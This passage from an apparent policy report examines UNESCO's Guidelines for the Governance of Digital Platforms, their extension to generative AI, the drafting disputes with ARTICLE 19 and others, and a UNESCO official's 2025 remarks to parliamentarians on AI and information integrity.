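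Global Partners Digital returned to the question in *Globalising Platform Regulation* (Rowe, 2025), which examined how rules from the EU, Britain and Australia were influencing Brazil, India, Indonesia, Morocco, Nigeria and Sri Lanka. Rowe found both convergence and divergence, with governments adapting foreign rules to local conditions. The study is a better test than the 2024 comparison of whether a model is spreading, because it examines influence and not just resemblance. Its six countries were chosen for their variety, so it can show how governments borrow rules but not how common borrowing is.

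The comparison in the 2024 paper could miss the influence of the Digital Services Act, as the example of Brazil shows. Rowe and colleagues analysed Bill 2630 as legislators first proposed it in 2020, before the European Commission had published its draft of the act. Barbosa da Nóbrega and Pelegrini Ratier (2025), in *The Brussels Effect on Digital Platform Regulation*, found that the bill reflected the act's influence, which must have appeared in later versions.

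Nigeria is harder to classify. Obia (2025), in *Digital policy and Nigeria's Platform Code of Practice*, describes the country's code as one of Africa's first moves towards co-regulation, which was already established in Europe. The 2024 paper listed the draft code under user rights, but also under strict custody and extensive monitoring. Both descriptions can be right if Nigeria borrowed a European structure and used it to give the state more power.

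Khilji had similarly said in Addis Ababa that governments cited Germany's 2017 law on illegal posts and a French law on online hate to justify their own restrictions, without the courts and legal protections that accompanied the original laws. Capacity4dev's *Globalising Platform Regulation*, a summary of Rowe's study on a European Commission website, also warns that rules can lead to excessive censorship or the suppression of dissent if governments don't adapt them to local conditions.

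The 2024 paper's first premise therefore holds for complete systems of regulation, since no country's has become the global norm, but it is less convincing for individual measures. A government can adopt only the duties it likes, such as those to report, assess risks or remove content, while independent regulators and courts are much harder to copy. This makes Bennett's proposal to align regulatory tools more realistic than harmonising whole laws, but also riskier, because very different governments can use the same transparency report or removal order.

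## UNESCO work on platforms and generative AI

At UNESCO, Buchser works on recommendations for governments choosing among such rules. Her job is to help what the Internet Governance Forum biography calls "key stakeholder groups" put the *Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms* into practice, especially where advanced AI is involved. These groups could be any of those for whom UNESCO wrote the Guidelines, namely policymakers, regulators, platforms, campaigners and the news media.

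### What UNESCO asks of states and platforms

The Guidelines are advice, not a treaty or a model law. UNESCO wants to protect free expression while dealing with content that governments may restrict under international human rights law, and it relies on the same human rights test as the 2024 platform paper to do so.

Governments should disclose the number, type and legal basis of their requests for platforms to remove or block content. They should discourage officials from spreading disinformation. Any regulator that deals with platform content should be independent of the government and answer mainly to the legislature. Its members should be appointed on merit and, for a reasonable period after leaving, should not take paid work from the companies they regulated.

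UNESCO also says governments should not shut down the internet, require platforms to monitor everything users post, or threaten platform staff with criminal penalties over content moderation. Some governments in the 2024 comparison would have to change their laws to comply.

Under UNESCO's five principles, platforms should assess how their services affect human rights, follow human rights standards in design and moderation, be open about how they operate, give users clear information in their own languages, and answer for their decisions, including through appeals. A platform in a country with several major languages should have both human and automated moderation in all of them. Platforms should take a post down only as a last resort, after milder measures such as showing it to fewer people or cutting off its advertising revenue. Platforms should also give vetted researchers access to data.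 The detailed reporting duties may apply mainly to larger companies.

These principles can work through companies' own rules, co-regulation or statute. But UNESCO wants governments to consider statutory regulation only where the regulator makes its decisions independently, and wants such laws to cover a platform's systems instead of individual posts. Courts should still be able to review whether a particular post is legal.

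### The dispute over the drafting

UNESCO began the process in September 2022 and held three open consultations between December 2022 and June 2023, which drew more than 1,540 submissions containing over 10,000 comments. In the conclusion of the Guidelines, UNESCO gives 134 as the number of countries involved in the whole process, but in the foreword it gives the same number for a single conference in Paris in February 2023.

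The most basic objection was that UNESCO should not be writing such a text at all. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argued this in 2023 about the third draft. It warned that in the many countries without a truly independent regulator, governments could use the Guidelines to "legitimize tightening control over online public discourse and silencing of critics". It wanted UNESCO to pause and write broad principles instead.

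UNESCO argued that the problem was already global. Audrey Azoulay, then its director-general, argued in the foreword that platforms' algorithms favoured misinformation and hate speech because they were designed to hold people's attention. If each country responded in its own way, some responses would compromise human rights. UNESCO also said that many member states had asked for guidance, according to Global Partners Digital's *The final text of UNESCO’s Guidelines* (2023). This reasonably answers ARTICLE 19, since governments were going to regulate with or without advice, but a government that asks for guidance may also want approval.

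The final text addressed some of ARTICLE 19's more specific complaints. ARTICLE 19 feared that rules covering private messaging would weaken encryption, and UNESCO added that any definition of the platforms covered must not weaken it. ARTICLE 19 had also complained that the draft gave no clear criteria for which companies counted as large, and the final text lists factors such as reach, market share and how quickly posts can spread.

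Among the smaller changes, UNESCO replaced "consistency" with "convergence" after ARTICLE 19 rejected the aim of "as much worldwide consistency as possible" in regulation. But UNESCO still lets a regulator act against a platform that breaks its own policies. ARTICLE 19 opposed this power because those policies often forbid speech that human rights law protects. A government could therefore get a company to enforce a ban that the government could not lawfully impose itself.

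Global Partners Digital, which had supplied much of the data for the 2024 paper, judged the result "a more balanced approach". The title had changed from "regulating" platforms to "governance", which left room for arrangements other than state regulation. The text now had a section on the duties of states, which were missing from the first draft. The company had lobbied for the wording on encryption, so it was partly approving its own suggestions. But it also recorded wide criticism that the first drafters represented too narrow a range of views.

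Access Now, a digital rights organisation, was less satisfied. In its response, *UNESCO's guidelines for governing digital platforms* (2023), it welcomed the focus on moderation processes over types of content, but thought the language was vague enough for regulators to misuse and regretted that a planned glossary had not appeared. It also accused UNESCO of not disclosing who had commented. On 19 December 2023 it corrected this and acknowledged that UNESCO had published data on the consultations and had used the third round to reach groups and regions that took little part in the first two. It still thought the consultation periods were too short.

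The revisions improved the text but did less to reduce the risk that ARTICLE 19 had described. UNESCO insists that readers treat the Guidelines as a whole, which would rule out adopting the enforcement powers without the independent regulator. But it can't stop a government from doing so and citing UNESCO in support, as some governments had already cited German and French laws. Campaigners can quote the text too, and its sentence against criminal penalties for platform staff is clear enough to help them.

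### Applying the Guidelines to generative AI

The 2023 text contains little about generative AI, which produces text, images or sound at a user's request. Azoulay mentioned it as a future challenge, and under one clause platforms should label content "generated exclusively by machines".

UNESCO has since built on the Guidelines. It held a meeting in Paris on 11 February 2025, listed as UNESCO's *Working Lunch with Experts to follow up on the Guidelines* (2025), and presented them again at a session on 8 July, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Resilient Information Ecosystem* (2025). It also published an action plan for teaching platform users to judge what they read, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Global Action Plan to Empower Digital Platform Users*. These activities don't show that a government or platform has changed its rules because of the Guidelines.

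*The Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (UNESCO, 2025), a 34-page companion document, is the addition most relevant to Buchser's job. It keeps the five principles and the call for independent governance, and adds responsibilities because generative AI has risks of its own. It is again meant to avoid a patchwork of national rules that could weaken human rights.

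The catalogue record names no individual author, so there is no basis for attributing the document to Buchser, although its subject closely matches her job. The American University of Paris' *UNESCO Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms* reports that Claudia Roda, a professor there, joined a working session on the document's first draft with people from universities, technology companies, government agencies and international organisations.

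Human rights due diligence, the first of the five principles, is a good example of how the principles apply differently to platforms and AI models. It means looking for the harm a product might do to people's rights, reducing it and being open about the process. The two cases below are invented, but the duties in them come from the 2023 Guidelines.

UNESCO expects social networks to carry out an assessment before any significant design change and another ahead of a major vote. A company that wanted to change how it ranks posts a few months before an election, for example, would ask whether the new ranking might spread threats against women candidates or bury news in a minority language. It would consult the people most at risk, adjust the design and make someone at the most senior level responsible. It would also review its process periodically and publish the results.

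Suppose an AI company plans to release a new version of its chatbot before the same election. The timing, consultation and senior responsibility stay almost the same, but the company has to check different things, such as whether the chatbot invents polling dates, or repeats a false rumour about a candidate when asked in one language but not in another. The chatbot's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, so the company has to test it with many likely questions rather than review a collection of posts. It also has to repeat the questions, since the same question can produce different answers.

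The remedies for false content on platforms work less well for chatbots. A platform can label a false post, show it to fewer people or take it down. A chatbot's false answer may exist only in one person's conversation, so the company has to retrain the model, change its instructions or filter its answers, and then test it again. Appeals are also harder, because although UNESCO wants platforms to notify users whose posts they remove, a candidate whom a chatbot misdescribes in thousands of private conversations may never find out.

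It is also less clear who should do the assessment. A social network usually runs its own service, but an AI developer may sell access to its model to hundreds of other companies, or let anyone download and modify it. The developer knows how it trained the model, and the company using it knows who its users are and what they use it for, so neither could do a full assessment alone. A sensible rule would require each to assess the part it knows about, and the developer to share its test results.

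### What Buchser told parliamentarians in 2025

The only known public record of Buchser speaking for UNESCO is from a session for members of parliament at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway, which IGF (2025) lists for 23 June. The captioned transcript, IGF's *Digital deceit* (2025), contains her short talk, a reply to a question and a closing remark. She was presenting UNESCO's position, so the talk is better evidence of what she was working on than of where her own views might differ.

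Buchser began by saying that generative AI was changing "almost on a monthly basis" and that even technical experts struggled to keep up or to find solid evidence about it. But they largely agreed that it threatened the reliability of public information. She cited a report by the UN's advisory body on AI in which, by her account, 80 per cent of experts saw a strong risk.

She first discussed the risk of manipulation. Generative AI makes fake content easy to produce, and platforms carry it to a large audience. Another speaker, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, said her team had found 133 major deepfake campaigns around elections, and that more than a third of the elections held in 2024 had at least one. The team counted only campaigns that received significant coverage in English, and the count does not show whether any of them changed a result.

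Buchser thought the context and purpose of content mattered more than whether a machine had written it. For example, someone at the Forum might ask a chatbot to draft a LinkedIn post announcing that they were there, and the post would be true even though it was entirely AI-generated. This is a useful correction to the 2023 clause on labelling, since readers can't judge accuracy from a label that says only "made by AI". She still supported labels, but wanted them to include the content's origin and context.

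She also worried about journalism. A traditional search engine sends readers to news sites, while a chatbot summarises the news itself and, she said, is "notoriously bad" at citing sources. News sites lose visitors, and users trust the summaries too readily. Better citations would only partly solve this, because a reader who already has the answer has little reason to follow the link. UNESCO has since built on the Guidelines by drafting guidance on fair compensation for news, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches consultation on fair compensation for news in the AI era*. No source connects Buchser with the draft.

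She called the threat to diversity potentially "the most fundamental". She argued that AI models reproduce a particular view of the world because they learn mainly from English-language material produced in rich countries. This oversimplifies, since the large models also learn from many other languages. But languages with little text online remain at a disadvantage, and a chatbot that answers fluently in one of them may still be repeating English-language sources.

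Her advice on regulation was similar to the 2024 paper's. She advised governments to regulate systems and their worst outcomes, because controlling every post or algorithm was impossible and trying to do so would discourage free speech. She also said that people from different regions should have a say at every stage of an AI system's development, and that laws should leave room for co-regulation and voluntary commitments, especially on very technical matters.

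For generative AI, she wanted companies to reveal more about who uses their systems and with what effects, perhaps giving researchers and journalists preferential access. She also recommended teaching people to use the tools critically and investing public money in open technology and in languages that the market neglects.

The teaching proposal met the most resistance. Camille Grenier of the Forum on Information and Democracy had already told the session that such training was crucial but not enough on its own, and that its results needed more systematic study. Anusha Rahman, a Pakistani senator and former technology minister, thought platforms spread deepfakes because they profited from them. She said it was hard to ask parliamentarians to educate citizens instead of regulating while the platforms were doing the "brainwashing". Buchser had not proposed education as a substitute for law,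 but her talk did not address the companies' profits from false content. It was Grenier who replied to the senator, saying that platforms often ignored regulators in countries that were not important markets.

An Austrian member of parliament asked whether the EU's Digital Services Act went too far or not far enough. Without taking a side, Buchser pointed out that the act had been designed for countries that mostly had independent regulators. She thought two of its ideas could be useful elsewhere: regulating systems instead of content, and placing heavier duties on the biggest companies. Her answer was more cautious than the 2024 paper's prediction that parts of the act would become templates for others. It also took account of ARTICLE 19's warning about countries where regulators are not independent.

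A parliamentarian who appeared to be from Kenya asked whether African countries should write their own laws or "copy/paste" foreign ones, given that AI models depended on dominant languages. Buchser did not answer him directly. In her closing remark, she urged countries that felt pressure to "regulate now" to also invest in reliable information by digitising their languages and cultures and building local technology, but she did not say who should pay for it.
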